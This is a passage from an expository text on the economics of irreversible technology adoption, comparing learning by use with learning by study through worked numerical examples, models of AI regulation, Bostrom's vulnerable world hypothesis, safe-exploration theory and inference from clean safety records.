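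Knowledge is hard to withdraw for a different reason. Once a laboratory has published a method, anyone may have a copy, and the laboratory cannot make readers forget it. Secrecy is easier to reverse, since the laboratory can still publish later, although a rival may discover the method first. But using a method often also requires rare materials, expensive equipment or years of practice, in which case a government can still limit its use after publication. The step that nobody can undo may then come later, when the equipment becomes cheap or widely available.

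Economic dependence usually builds up gradually. A city that has just opened its first roads for cars can still reverse course easily. After decades of building homes and shops that people can reach only by car, it would have to rebuild much of itself. The technology may be no harder to switch off than before, but doing so would hurt more people. A society can limit this dependence by committing in stages. *An Irreversible Investment Problem with a Learning-by-Doing Feature* (Ekström, Kitapbayev and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which investing more brings faster learning, and under certain conditions the best policy is to invest gradually as confidence grows.

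Growing dependence on a technology is more dangerous when evidence about it comes slowly. Suppose that in the running example the loss from abandoning the technology rises by 2 with each year of use, and only use can show whether the technology is good. If one year of use is enough to find out, trying the technology is worth about 12.3, compared with 10 for never trying it. If it takes two years, trying is worth 10.9. If it takes three, trying is worth 9.7, so the society does better to stay with the old technology, even though it could still abandon the new one after learning whether it is good.

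## Must a technology be used before its dangers can be known?

If the society can drop the new technology at no cost, it can find out whether the technology is good either by using it for a year or by keeping the old one while scientists study it. In the earlier examples, the one-year trial was worth 13.4 and a conclusive one-year study 13.6. If the study takes two years, the trial is better:

value of a two-year study = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 14 = 13.24

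The study is the better choice if it takes less than about a year and a half. A less promising technology justifies a longer study, because trying it would lose more on average. With a 20% chance of success, a study of up to 4.8 years is better than a trial. Potential damage during the trial also justifies a longer study. In the original example, if a bad technology did damage worth 2 in its trial year, even a five-year study would be better than a trial.

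These comparisons assume that scientists can learn from a study whatever society would learn from using the technology. Learning by waiting comes from time and study, while learning by doing comes from use. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, point out that earlier models of regulation each included only one kind of learning. As a result, two of those models, both about artificial intelligence (AI), lead to nearly opposite recommendations.

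### When evidence comes with time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which every sector can switch from an old technology to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, meaning it turns out to have very harmful uses. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will happen. If one does, it comes at a random time, and some sectors that have adopted the technology cannot switch back. One of their examples is secondary education, where it may be impossible to withdraw language models even after they have clearly harmed students' learning.

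Let O be a sector's yearly output with the old technology, N its output with the new one, and D the yearly damage if it is still using the new one after a disaster. O grows at a rate gₒ, while N and D both grow at the faster rate gₙ. The sector should use the new technology if:

N − O > μλη × [O / (ρ − gₒ) + (D − N) / (ρ − gₙ)]

The left side is the sector's gain this year from using the new technology. The right side is the expected loss from a disaster this year:

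- μ is the current probability that the technology is the kind that leads to a disaster.
- λ is the hazard rate, the chance per year that the disaster happens if it is coming and has not happened yet.
- η is the chance that the sector then cannot switch back.
- The bracket is the loss to a sector that cannot switch back. It loses the old technology's output for ever and suffers damage beyond what the new technology produces. ρ is the yearly discount rate, and dividing a yearly amount by ρ minus its growth rate gives the present value of the whole stream.

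As years pass without a disaster, μ falls. If it starts at 20% and λ is 5% a year, it reaches about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. This resembles the earlier case of a user who watches for breakdowns, except that news arrives at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Society therefore learns nothing from a sector that adopts early. Acemoglu and Lensman made this assumption for simplicity, and defend it by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses of a technology before it is widespread.

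In their numerical example, the two technologies start out equally productive, the old one improves by 2% a year, and the discount rate is 4%. The chance of an eventual disaster is 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because the example also covers lesser harms. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. When it does, half of the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back, and the yearly damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output.

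Suppose the new technology improves by 2.6% a year. After 30 years without a disaster, it produces about 20% more than the old one, and μ has fallen to 5.3%. For a sector whose damage would be twice its output, the expected loss is 18% of the old technology's output, so the sector should switch. If the damage would be three times its output, the expected loss is 29%, and the sector should wait. Applying the same formula to all sectors gives these paths, as long as no disaster happens:

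| | New technology improves by 2.6% a year | New technology improves by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| First sectors adopt | after 18 years | after 9 years |
| Share of sectors using it after 20 years | 3% | 5% |
| Share after 30 years | 29% | 14% |
| Share after 40 years | 78% | 30% |
| Last sectors adopt | after about 43 years | after about 59 years |

Adoption is gradual because the sectors differ in how much damage they would suffer. If they were identical, the formula implies that they would all switch on the same day. Adoption also speeds up over time because the expected loss is proportional to μ, so each time μ halves, sectors with roughly twice as much excess damage can switch. This speed-up is less general than the delay. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) shows that when sectors differ in how much they would gain instead, learning tends to make adoption slow down over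 time.

The faster-growing technology enters the first sectors sooner but takes longer to reach the rest. Faster growth makes the technology more useful but also makes a disaster worse, because the damage grows with the technology's abilities. Faster growth also gives more weight to the distant future, so a few years' delay matters less compared with permanent damage. The present value of a loss that grows with the technology is 71 times its current yearly size at 2.6% growth and 500 times at 3.8%.

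That jump depends on a growth rate very close to the 4% discount rate. If the growth rate reached the discount rate, the best policy would be to barely adopt the technology. The result also requires large damages that grow with the technology. When damages are fixed at their initial size, as in the appendix, adoption is much quicker, and faster growth speeds it up. Acemoglu and Lensman think that growing damages fit AI better, since a more capable model can do more harm in the wrong hands.

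As with quasi-option value, this caution doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, because the planner in the model is risk-neutral and cares only about the average outcome. If every sector could switch back, η would be zero, and each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it was more productive than the old one. The model leaves out any way early use could help, and Acemoglu and Lensman suggest studying experiments in a few sectors as a next step.

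### When evidence comes only with use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes that harm shows up only if people use the technology. In each of two periods, society chooses what share of its activities will use it. If the technology is harmful, the chance that society finds out during the first period equals the share of activities using it then. Using it in a tenth of activities gives a 10% chance of discovering the harm, and using it in all of them makes discovery certain.

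Suppose full use yields a benefit of 1 per period, and a harmful technology also does damage of 4, for a net loss of 3. The second period counts 0.9 times as much as the first. If the society could learn nothing about the danger, it should use the technology when the chance that it is harmful, μ, is below 25%.

If the society can undo adoption, it should use the technology either everywhere or nowhere in the first period. Using it everywhere yields 1 − 4μ on average and settles the question, so the society continues only if the technology is safe:

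value of full adoption = 1 − 4μ + 0.9 × (1 − μ) = 1.9 − 4.9μ

This is positive if μ is below 38.8%. If μ is between 25% and 38.8%, the society should accept an expected loss in the first period to learn, much as a gambler tries an unfamiliar machine. At a 20% chance of harm, it should use the technology everywhere immediately.

If adoption is permanent, the society has to keep whatever share x it adopted in the first period, even after discovering harm. As long as the absence of a warning would lead it to adopt the technology everywhere in the second period, the value is:

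(x + 0.9) × (1 − 4μ) + 2.7μ × x(1 − x)

The part before the plus sign is the average payoff from using the technology in a share x of activities now and in all of them later. The rest is the value of learning. A larger x makes a warning more likely, but leaves a smaller share, 1 − x, for the warning to protect. Learning is therefore worth most when half of the society adopts. Adding the immediate payoff gives the best share:

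x = 1/2 + (1 − 4μ) / 5.4μ

At a 20% chance of harm, the best share, x, is 68.5%. If the chance of harm is below 14.9%, the formula gives more than 100%, so the society should adopt the technology everywhere at once. If it is above 28.6%, the society should not adopt the technology at all. Just below 28.6%, the best share is still about 41%, because a much smaller trial would be unlikely to reveal the harm. Some formulas in Gans's 2024 draft differ from the ones used here because those in the draft do not follow from its payoffs.

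Gans also considers "lab learning", in which evidence arrives at the same rate whatever the level of use, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. With the same payoffs, and a laboratory study that settles the question by the second period, the best first-period shares are:

| Chance of harm | Reversible, harm shows only in use | Reversible, study settles it | Permanent, harm shows only in use | Permanent, study settles it |
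|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% | 0% |
| 27% | 100% | 0% | 45% | 0% |
| 35% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If a technology has a 20% chance of being harmful and the choice to adopt it is permanent, a society should hold back completely when a study will show whether it is harmful, but adopt it in most activities when only using it can show this. Waiting for an imperfect study is still justified if the study has more than a 37% chance of detecting harm when there is any. Gans's published version (2025) likewise concludes that learning by doing generally favours faster adoption, especially if the society can reverse it.

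The 69% figure depends on how much a small trial can reveal. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) uses a more flexible assumption, in which a trial with n users has a (n/κ)ᵃ chance of producing an answer, where κ is the number of users needed to be certain of getting one and a is below 1. The smaller a is, the more the first few users reveal. If κ is the whole population and a is 0.1, a trial covering 1% of people has a 63% chance of revealing harm. Putting this into Gans's model cuts the best first-period share from 69% to 15%. In this case, the need to learn from use is a reason for a limited trial but gives little support to rapid adoption.

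A warning is also worth more if the society can act on it. Gans notes that learning that one design is dangerous helps little if nobody has developed another. Military needs, for example, influenced which nuclear reactors countries developed, at the expense of designs that might have been safer. Gans therefore recommends funding alternative designs even while one dominates the market. Preparing to limit the damage also helps, and it makes the warning less important. If such preparations cut the damage from 4 to 3, full adoption would be best at a 20% chance of harm even if adoption were permanent.

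### Studying one technology while using another

Many societies can learn about a new technology both by using it and by studying it without using it, though not equally fast. Lizzeri and colleagues model this by giving the decision-maker a fixed amount of attention and requiring that a share *a* of it go to whichever option is in use. If *a* is 1, the only way to learn about a technology is to use it, as in the bandit problem. If *a* is 0.5, someone who uses the old technology can study the new one, but learns about it half as fast as they would by using it. If *a* is 0, they can learn as fast by studying the new technology as by using it.

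When the old technology is safe, the decision-maker should use the new one if the probability that it is good is above:

p = (r + λ(1 − a))s / ((r + λ)g − λas)

Here s, g and r are still the safe payoff, the good payoff and the discount rate, and λ is the yearly rate at which conclusive news arrives under full attention. With the numbers from the good-news example, the cut-off is still 8.7% if people can learn only from use. It rises to 35% if study is half as fast as use, and to 50% if study is equally fast. In that last case the society uses whichever technology yields more on average, because use brings no extra information. A society that gives the new technology a 40% chance of being good should keep the old one and study the new one if study is at least 63% as fast as use.

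Studying a new technology without using it is most valuable when the decision-maker is moderately doubtful about it. In the running example, a conclusive one-year study adds 0.45 to the society's prospects if the chance of success is 5%, 0.82 if it is 9%, and 0.2 if it is 40%. At 5%, the society would not have tried the technology, and the study will probably show that it was right. At 9%, a trial is barely worthwhile, and the study provides the same information without the trial's likely losses. At 50% or more, the study adds nothing, because the society would use the technology anyway and learn just as quickly.

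How quickly evidence arrives has a similar effect. Separate study helps most when the answer would take a moderate time to arrive. If a few days of use would reveal it, the loss from a trial is so small that a separate study is hardly needed, and if either method would take centuries, studying doesn't help much. Study also helps most when a society is moderately patient, because a very patient one loses little by comparison from a long trial, and a very impatient one has little use for what it learns.

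Separating study from use also changes which technology deserves attention when both are uncertain. Suppose technology A yields 2 a year with probability 60%, technology B yields 4 with probability 20%, and conclusive news about a technology arrives after one year of attention on average. A has the higher expected yearly payoff, 1.2 compared with 0.8. But if people could learn only from use, they should use B, since its Gittins index is 2.9 and A's is 1.9. If they can study freely, they should use A and study B. Good news about B is less likely than bad news about A, but it would raise their expected yearly payoff by 2.8, while bad news about A would let them switch to B and gain only 0.8. A technology's better chance of success can thus be a reason to study the other one, whereas in the bandit problem it always makes an option more attractive to explore.

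The model assumes that study and use reveal the same facts and differ only in speed. But there are some dangers that no amount of outside study would reveal.

### Which dangers show before wide use

Laboratory tests can reveal a technology's dangers before it is used if it behaves in the laboratory as it will in the world. For example, a beam that breaks under a given load in a test will probably break under the same load in a house. Gans says regulators already rely on testing before use in areas such as drugs, medical treatments and building codes.

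Rare harms are harder to find, even if the technology behaves the same way outside the laboratory. If a drug seriously injures one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has only a 26% chance of including even one such injury. Among a million users, there would be about 100. Scale matters here because it provides more observations, and careful monitoring of the first users can reveal the problem long before everyone takes the drug.

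Other harms take time to appear, so a small trial can include enough people and still end before they fall ill. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, short-run effects can differ from long-run ones, so a successful test reduces uncertainty but doesn't remove it. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for side effects that become visible only after a technology has been used widely enough for long enough. Neither years of laboratory study nor a rapid release would then reveal the problem by itself. Later evidence can also change what an earlier, smaller trial seemed to show.

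Tests are least reliable when the outcome depends on how people adapt. Gans points out that generative AI could make students' work harder to assess and so discourage them from studying, but could eventually give them personal teaching. A short classroom trial might reveal the harm and miss the benefit. A social media algorithm could seem harmless in a short test but change people's behaviour once it is widely used. A regulator who relies on short tests may therefore block a useful product or approve a harmful one.

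Some effects appear only when a technology is widely used. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, lists misinformation and the replacement of workers among the harms that are hard to assess without real deployment. One company can run a trial to find out whether software does a clerk's job well, but not whether clerks will find other work once every company has the software, because nearly all the other employers are still hiring during the trial.

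Deliberate misuse is easier to investigate in advance. A developer can hire experts to attack a product or try to do harm with it, which is called red-teaming. It can also limit who has access. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model to selected organisations. Guerreiro and colleagues see this as an example of a company limiting a release to learn about the risks, which many people thought implausible when the researchers first presented their work. The project also served to protect the organisations, which used the model to secure their own software.

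Regulators have set up similar trials, often called sandboxes, in which companies test products on a limited number of users under supervision. More than 50 financial regulators have adopted the approach since Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced it in 2015, and the United States and Germany use it for self-driving vehicles. A sandbox can show whether a financial product misleads its customers or whether a car fails to stop. Guerreiro and colleagues say that financial sandboxes also reveal risks to the whole system. This claim is less convincing, because such risks often arise when many institutions rely on the same product.

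The dangerous version of a technology that is still developing may not exist yet. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan (2026) considers when an AI laboratory should do its safety research. Research on later, stronger models may be more productive, and its results have less time to become outdated. But if the laboratory waits for those models, it has to run the earlier ones without the protection that research could have provided. In a scenario based on forecasts by the AI Futures Project, the policy with the smallest loss to customers, among those that do the safety research first, pauses development for 7.5 months and reduces the value customers receive over five years by 4.1%. The 4.1% estimate depends on safety research being as productive as the forecasts imply, and nobody has measured how much such research reduces the risk.

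Technologies are hardest to judge when their harms appear only after wide use, by which time they are difficult to withdraw. Gans's column *The right way to regulate AI*, in the Oman Observer, gives the example of social media. Many people now worry that it damages children's mental health, but the platforms are so widespread that regulators have no simple remedy. Economic Policy's summary argues that if people cannot learn about the harms during a pause, society has to push forward unless people are "really worried". With the payoffs used above, however, a 29% chance of harm is enough to rule out permanent adoption, even if nobody learns anything by waiting.

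In the column, Gans advises running more small experiments while the damage is still easy to limit, and finding ways to make adoption easier to reverse. Reversibility is especially valuable in the model. At a 20% chance of harm, permanent adoption is worth 0.43 if the society can learn only from use, and 0.72 if a laboratory study will settle the question. Reversible adoption is worth 0.92, even without a laboratory study.

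## What can a learner guarantee when one trial may be fatal?

In the examples so far, a failed trial cost the society some years of benefit, and the society then carried on. Now suppose there is a chance q that the trial year ends all later payoffs, whether the technology is good or bad. The society still gets 0.8 on average from the trial year, but it reaches the future worth 14 only if it survives:

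value of trying = 0.8 + 0.9 × (1 − q) × 14 = 13.4 − 12.6q

Never trying is worth 10, so trying is better as long as q is below about 27%. By this calculation, the society should accept more than a one-in-four chance of destruction for a 40% chance of doubling its yearly benefit. Few people would agree, because the calculation includes no value for survival beyond the payoffs that would be lost.

The limit hardly changes if the society is more patient. With a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.9, it is 28%, because a longer future adds as much to the gain from a good technology as to the loss from ruin. But if a good technology yielded 10 a year instead of 2, the society would accept a risk of up to 86%.

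Danger does strengthen the case for studying first. At q = 5%, the trial is worth 12.77. If a harmless study would settle whether the technology is good and show how to avoid the danger, it is better than the trial as long as it takes less than about 3.5 years. When the trial is harmless, the limit is a year and a half.

### Many small risks

A 5% risk of ruin is far below the 27% limit, so a society that judges each trial separately would accept it every time. Over twenty independent trials, its chance of ruin is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A hundred trials at 1% each are about as dangerous.

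Expected payoffs hide this risk. Suppose each trial, if the society survives it, has a 40% chance of doubling the current yearly benefit. Ignoring what the society gives up during the trial year, each trial multiplies the average benefit by 1.4 × 0.95 = 1.33, where 0.95 is the chance of survival. After twenty trials, the average is about 300 times its starting level, although the society has probably been destroyed. That average comes entirely from the minority of cases in which the society survives, where the benefit averages about 840 times its starting level. Another trial would raise the overall average again, but a society that always accepted another would almost certainly be destroyed eventually.

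To keep the total risk over twenty trials below 5%, the society would have to limit the risk of each trial to about 0.26%. It can continue forever with a limited total risk only if the risk per trial falls quickly enough. For example, if the first trial carries a 5% risk and each later trial carries half the risk of the one before, the chance of ever being ruined stays below 10%.

These figures assume that the risks are independent. If the 5% reflects uncertainty about a single fact, such as whether a whole class of experiments is deadly, the first trial reveals the answer, and the total risk of all twenty trials is still 5%.

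### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck. Nobody can put a ball back either because, as he writes, "we can invent but we cannot un-invent." If the urn holds a black ball and people keep drawing, they will eventually reach it.

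Bostrom's more limited formal hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, states cannot reliably stop small groups from committing terrible crimes, the world has no dependable way to solve global problems together, and a few people would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. Devastation here includes the death of 15% of the world's population, which a civilisation might survive. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

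Most of Bostrom's examples do not involve a fatal first trial. In one, anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, and the danger would come from the number of people able to do it. The first nuclear test is closer to the running example. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realised that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory, ordered calculations, which indicated that it would not, and the test in 1945 confirmed them. In 1954 American scientists predicted that a new bomb would yield 6 megatons, and at most 8. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in the calculation of the bomb's yield and not in the one about the atmosphere.

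The urn is a simple model in which each ball has a fixed colour that nobody can see before the draw. Bostrom himself suggests adding textures that give a clue to a ball's colour, elastic bands that link some balls so that one drags others out with it, and many competing hands reaching in at once. The astronomer Milan Ćirković goes further and proposes a map of possible technologies that would show in advance where the dangerous ones lie.

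Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, objects to the assumption that the colours are fixed. Whether a new pathogen causes a pandemic depends partly on how well people's immune systems can respond to it, so a dangerous discovery in one century may be a minor one in another. Nielsen also points out that inventors use what they understand rather than searching at random, so they can find destructive arrangements of matter that nature would not have reached by chance in billions of years.

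Better understanding doesn't always make the search safer, as Nielsen shows with an imaginary planet. Its air is carbon dioxide and its sand is magnesium with a thin protective coating. Fire is unknown there, and the idea that one could consume the planet would seem absurd. The first people to learn enough chemistry to see the danger would also know how to start the fire.

Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, replaces the urn with a robot exploring a landscape that contains both rewards and fatal traps. The robot will end its search in a trap if it is too bold, and will miss most of the rewards if it is too cautious. Manheim adds that civilisation could collapse without drawing a black ball, because each useful technology makes it depend on more things that can fail. If a system needs fifty parts and each has an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year, the system fails in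 about 40% of years. Testing each part would not reveal the problem. This argument assumes that people keep preferring efficiency to resilience, but Manheim acknowledges that engineers have built computer networks that keep working when parts of them fail.

None of this gives a value for q. The urn illustrates why a small risk matters if people take it repeatedly, but it doesn't show how many black balls there are, or whether there are any.

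### Why learning algorithms assume that mistakes can be repaired

The 27% limit is useful only to someone who knows q and the chance that the technology is good. Computer scientists have asked whether a learner can guarantee good results without such knowledge. In the ordinary bandit problem it can, because under Robbins's rule, which keeps returning to both coins, the average loss approaches zero whatever the coins' biases.

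Similar guarantees exist for more complicated problems, but nearly all of them assume that no single mistake does too much harm. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, observe that most such algorithms essentially try every kind of behaviour to see what works. To make this harmless, theorists may assume that actions have no lasting effects, that someone periodically resets the learner to its starting point, or that the learner can get from any situation to any other. They may also judge the learner only on how well it does from its current situation. By that standard, a driver who has wrecked the car is performing perfectly, because nothing they do afterwards could get it moving again.

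Theorists can guarantee little without some such assumption. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate this with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high rewards for ever and the other to low rewards for ever, and the learner has no way to tell which is which before choosing. Whichever action it takes could be the wrong one. A learner can avoid this problem only if errors are recoverable, it has prior knowledge, or someone helps it.

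### An agent that tries everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that meeting even a modest standard, asymptotic optimality, can be fatal to an agent. Their agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Its environment can follow any rule, even a random one, as long as a computer could calculate the probabilities. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best it could get from its current position. It doesn't have to make up for past mistakes, so an agent stuck in a trap counts as optimal if no agent could do better there.

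The theorem is that for any event, such as the agent's destruction, with probability 1 either the event occurs or the agent permanently loses any recognisable opportunity to cause it. Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if it can no longer destroy itself, because in the real world this would mean losing most of its ability to act. Even a person who can use a pen, for instance, has the means to seriously harm themselves.

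The proof supposes that the agent has tried a course of action only a finite number of times, say ten, although it keeps getting the chance to try it again. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen but gives the maximum reward forever after an eleventh try. Because the agent is guaranteed to do well in every computable environment, including this one, it must eventually try again. The same argument applies after eleven tries or a million, so the agent keeps trying everything forever. If one course of action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent survives 1,000 attempts with probability 37% and 10,000 with probability 0.005%.

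This requires what Cohen and colleagues call the "No Heaven" assumption, that no course of action in the actual environment brings nearly the maximum reward for ever. An agent that already had such a reward would gain nothing from further experiments. The assumption matters less than it might seem, because the existing asymptotically optimal agents, including one that uses a generalised version of Thompson's rule, try everything even without it.

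The proof relies mainly on the guarantee that the agent will do well in every computable environment. An agent that only maximises its expected payoff under a prior has no such guarantee. Like the society in the good-news example, it may stop exploring once another try is no longer worth the payoff it would give up. One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, and so accepted that he might be missing something wonderful. Societies that want to survive have to accept the same about some technologies. The theorem doesn't establish when the agent will be destroyed, and it doesn't imply that a society will be destroyed if it explores for a while and then stops.

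### Building a reserve before exploring

Sometimes ruin comes from a series of small losses. In *The Survival Bandit Problem*, Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022) study a gambler who starts with a limited budget, wins or loses at most 1 in each round, and must stop when the money runs out. Their examples are an investor and a medical trial that an ethics committee will halt if patients do too badly.

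Riou and colleagues proved that when the gambler can be ruined, no rule can make the average loss approach zero for every set of machines. For any rule, there is a set of machines on which some other rule earns more, by an amount that grows in proportion to the length of the game. This is because early play affects the chance of ruin, and a gambler who is ruined early misses the winnings from every later round. The researchers therefore look for rules that nobody could improve for one set of machines without making them worse for another.

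Surviving and earning can require different machines. Suppose the gambler starts with 3, plays up to 1,000 rounds, and knows the odds:

| | Chance of winning 1 | Chance of losing 1 | Average per round | Chance of eventual ruin | Average total winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A only | 60% | 30% | 0.30 | 12.5% | about 263 |
| Machine B only | 20% | 5% | 0.15 | 1.6% | about 148 |
| B until the budget reaches 10, then A | – | – | – | 1.7% | about 289 |

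Machine A pays more on average, but B is safer because its wins outnumber its losses by four to one. The best of these plans uses B to build a reserve before switching to A. A gambler who doesn't know the odds should likewise begin with whatever seems to be working, and explore once the budget is large enough to absorb the losses.

This is sensible advice for a society whose experiments risk only money, crops or a limited number of lives. It doesn't help in the running example, where the trial ends everything with probability q however rich the society has become.

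### Asking for help

In Plaut and colleagues' model, each payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the learner tries to maximise the product of the payoffs. A learner with a payoff of 0.999 in every round has a high average payoff but only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. The usual aim of reducing the average loss to zero is therefore too weak, and the total loss must approach zero instead.

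The learner can ask a mentor what to do in its current situation and reuse the answer in similar ones. Using the mentor's answer for situation x′ in situation x reduces the chance of safety by at most L times the distance between x and x′, where L is a fixed number. Advice for a very similar situation is therefore nearly as safe as advice for the current one.

Even this is not enough in general. In some cases, a learner that asks for help less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor could certainly have avoided, because situations vary so much that most resemble nothing the learner has asked about. The guarantee holds again if the mentor's way of choosing is also simple enough that an ordinary algorithm could learn it if mistakes were harmless. Then, as the number of rounds grows, the learner's total extra risk compared with the mentor's and the share of rounds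 in which it needs help both approach zero. In their later work, Plaut and colleagues extend the result to earning high rewards as well as avoiding catastrophe, with no resets and an unlimited number of situations.

Cohen and colleagues also designed an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor. It defers more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's action, and less often as time passes. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and in a simple simulation it did better. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert, but people must be able to trust it not to cause the disaster.

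### When the estimate of danger is wrong

Without a mentor, a learner has to rely on its own estimate of the danger. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) simulates what happens if that estimate is badly wrong. Each learner chose between two machines, one that gave a reward of 1 on 70% of pulls and one that did so on 30%, without knowing which was which. In a risky world, each pull of the 70% machine also carried a small chance of losing 1,000.

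Some learners used Bayes' rule and started with a probability that the world was risky. Another, the "infra-Bayesian" learner, gave no probability to this and chose whatever had the best result in the worst case. The loss in the table is the expected payoff a learner gave up compared with someone who knew the true world:

| Share of worlds that are risky | Learner | Catastrophe rate | Median loss |
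|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Worst-case | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Worst-case | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In mostly risky worlds, a learner with an accurate prior did as well as one that prepared for the worst. The learner that expected safety kept using the trapped machine because it gave high rewards until the catastrophe. Thompson's rule gave little protection under the wrong prior, where the catastrophe rate was 64.5%. Under the accurate prior, its extra exploration raised the rate from 4% to 7.5%.

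Caution led to larger losses in mostly safe worlds. The worst-case learner's median loss equaled 99 pulls of the worse machine, which yields 0.4 less per pull, compared with one pull for the Bayesian. The experiment is an extreme test, because the wrong prior was off by a factor of 99. The catastrophe was a large loss that the learner survived and could still learn from.

In the running example, a society that thinks q is 1% values the trial at 13.3 and goes ahead. If q is really 30%, the trial is worth only 9.6 and the society should have refused. The society would use the result of a harmless trial to correct its mistaken prior, but nobody survives a fatal trial to do this.

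Preparing for the worst is not a good general rule either. Even if the trial is harmless, its worst outcome is a useless year followed by a return to the old technology. That outcome is worth 9, while never trying is worth 10, so a society that looked only at the worst case would refuse this trial just as it would refuse a trial that could destroy it.

### A society without a mentor

A society considering a wholly new technology cannot ask anyone who has already used it, but it can take its own past practice, which it knows it can survive, as its mentor. The learners that Plaut and colleagues describe are only guaranteed to do about as well as their mentor, so this society will keep the old technology and get 10, even if the new one is good. Plaut and colleagues mention an earlier result by Vanessa Kosoy, in which a learner can eventually do as well as possible if its mentor never takes a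 fatal action and sometimes takes the best one. No such mentor exists if the best action is to use something nobody has ever used.

One country can act as a mentor to another if the danger stays within the mentor's borders. For example, a country can watch another try a new type of dam. But if a failure would destroy everyone, the watching country would not survive to learn from it.

Experts can give advice about a technology they haven't used, but their safety record may overstate how well they can judge its dangers. Cohen and colleagues note that a mentor may avoid some very dangerous actions only because the actions are complicated and unfamiliar, and might not recognise the danger if someone proposed them. For example, an engineer who has never caused a disaster with familiar machines may still misjudge a new one.

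Similarity to a technology known to be safe is better at limiting the risk of small changes than of large ones. Suppose the risk rises by at most 1 percentage point for each unit of difference from the safe technology. A design two units away then has a risk of at most 2%. For a design forty units away, the limit is 40%, which is too loose to justify a trial even if the society cares only about its expected payoff. Theory can sometimes justify a larger change, as it did before the first nuclear test, but the society then depends on the calculation being right.

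Moving forward in small steps may not solve this, even though each success could serve as the familiar case for the next step. A mentor in these models knows which action is safe, while a society that has completed a step knows only that it survived. Plaut and colleagues point out that people in the real world can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. A society that survives a trial with a 5% chance of ruin usually sees exactly what it would have seen if the chance had been zero.

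## How much does the absence of disaster prove?

A quiet year is evidence that a technology is safe, but it is weak evidence if a dangerous technology would probably have had a quiet year too. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a technology carries a 5% yearly hazard of disaster and an 80% chance that it carries none. The dangerous kind gets through ten years without a disaster with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, so after ten quiet years Bayes' rule gives:

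posterior = (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.92 = 13%

It would take 63 quiet years to bring the probability down to 1%. The sectors in Acemoglu and Lensman's model wait for the same kind of decline before they adopt. A lower hazard takes even longer to rule out, and a delay between cause and harm wastes the early years:

| Years without disaster | 5% hazard, harm appears at once | 1% hazard, harm appears at once | 5% hazard, harm appears ten years later |
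|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 13% | 18% | 20% |
| 30 | 5% | 16% | 8% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 8% | 0.2% |

If a technology's harm takes ten years to appear, the absence of visible harm in the first ten years is no evidence that it is safe, because a dangerous technology would have the same record, however many people used it. A clean record is especially misleading when use is growing rapidly. If use doubles every year and harm takes five years to appear, only about 3% of all use so far is old enough to have caused visible harm.

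### The rule of three

Someone without a definite prior can still work out which probabilities of disaster a clean record makes implausible. If each trial has a probability h of disaster, the chance that n trials all go well is (1 − h)ⁿ. This chance falls below 5% once h is above roughly 3/n, so statisticians often use 3/n as an upper limit on h. The limit is 3% after 100 clean trials and 0.3% after 1,000.

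A cautious society would need a very long record to satisfy itself this way. In the earlier example, a society planning twenty trials had to keep the risk of each below about 0.26% to hold the total risk below 5%. Establishing this from experience alone would take about 1,170 clean trials. A clean record is also weaker evidence about a long future than it seems. Someone who starts out thinking every value of h is equally likely, and then sees 100 clean trials, should still put the probability of at least one disaster in the next 100 at almost 50%.

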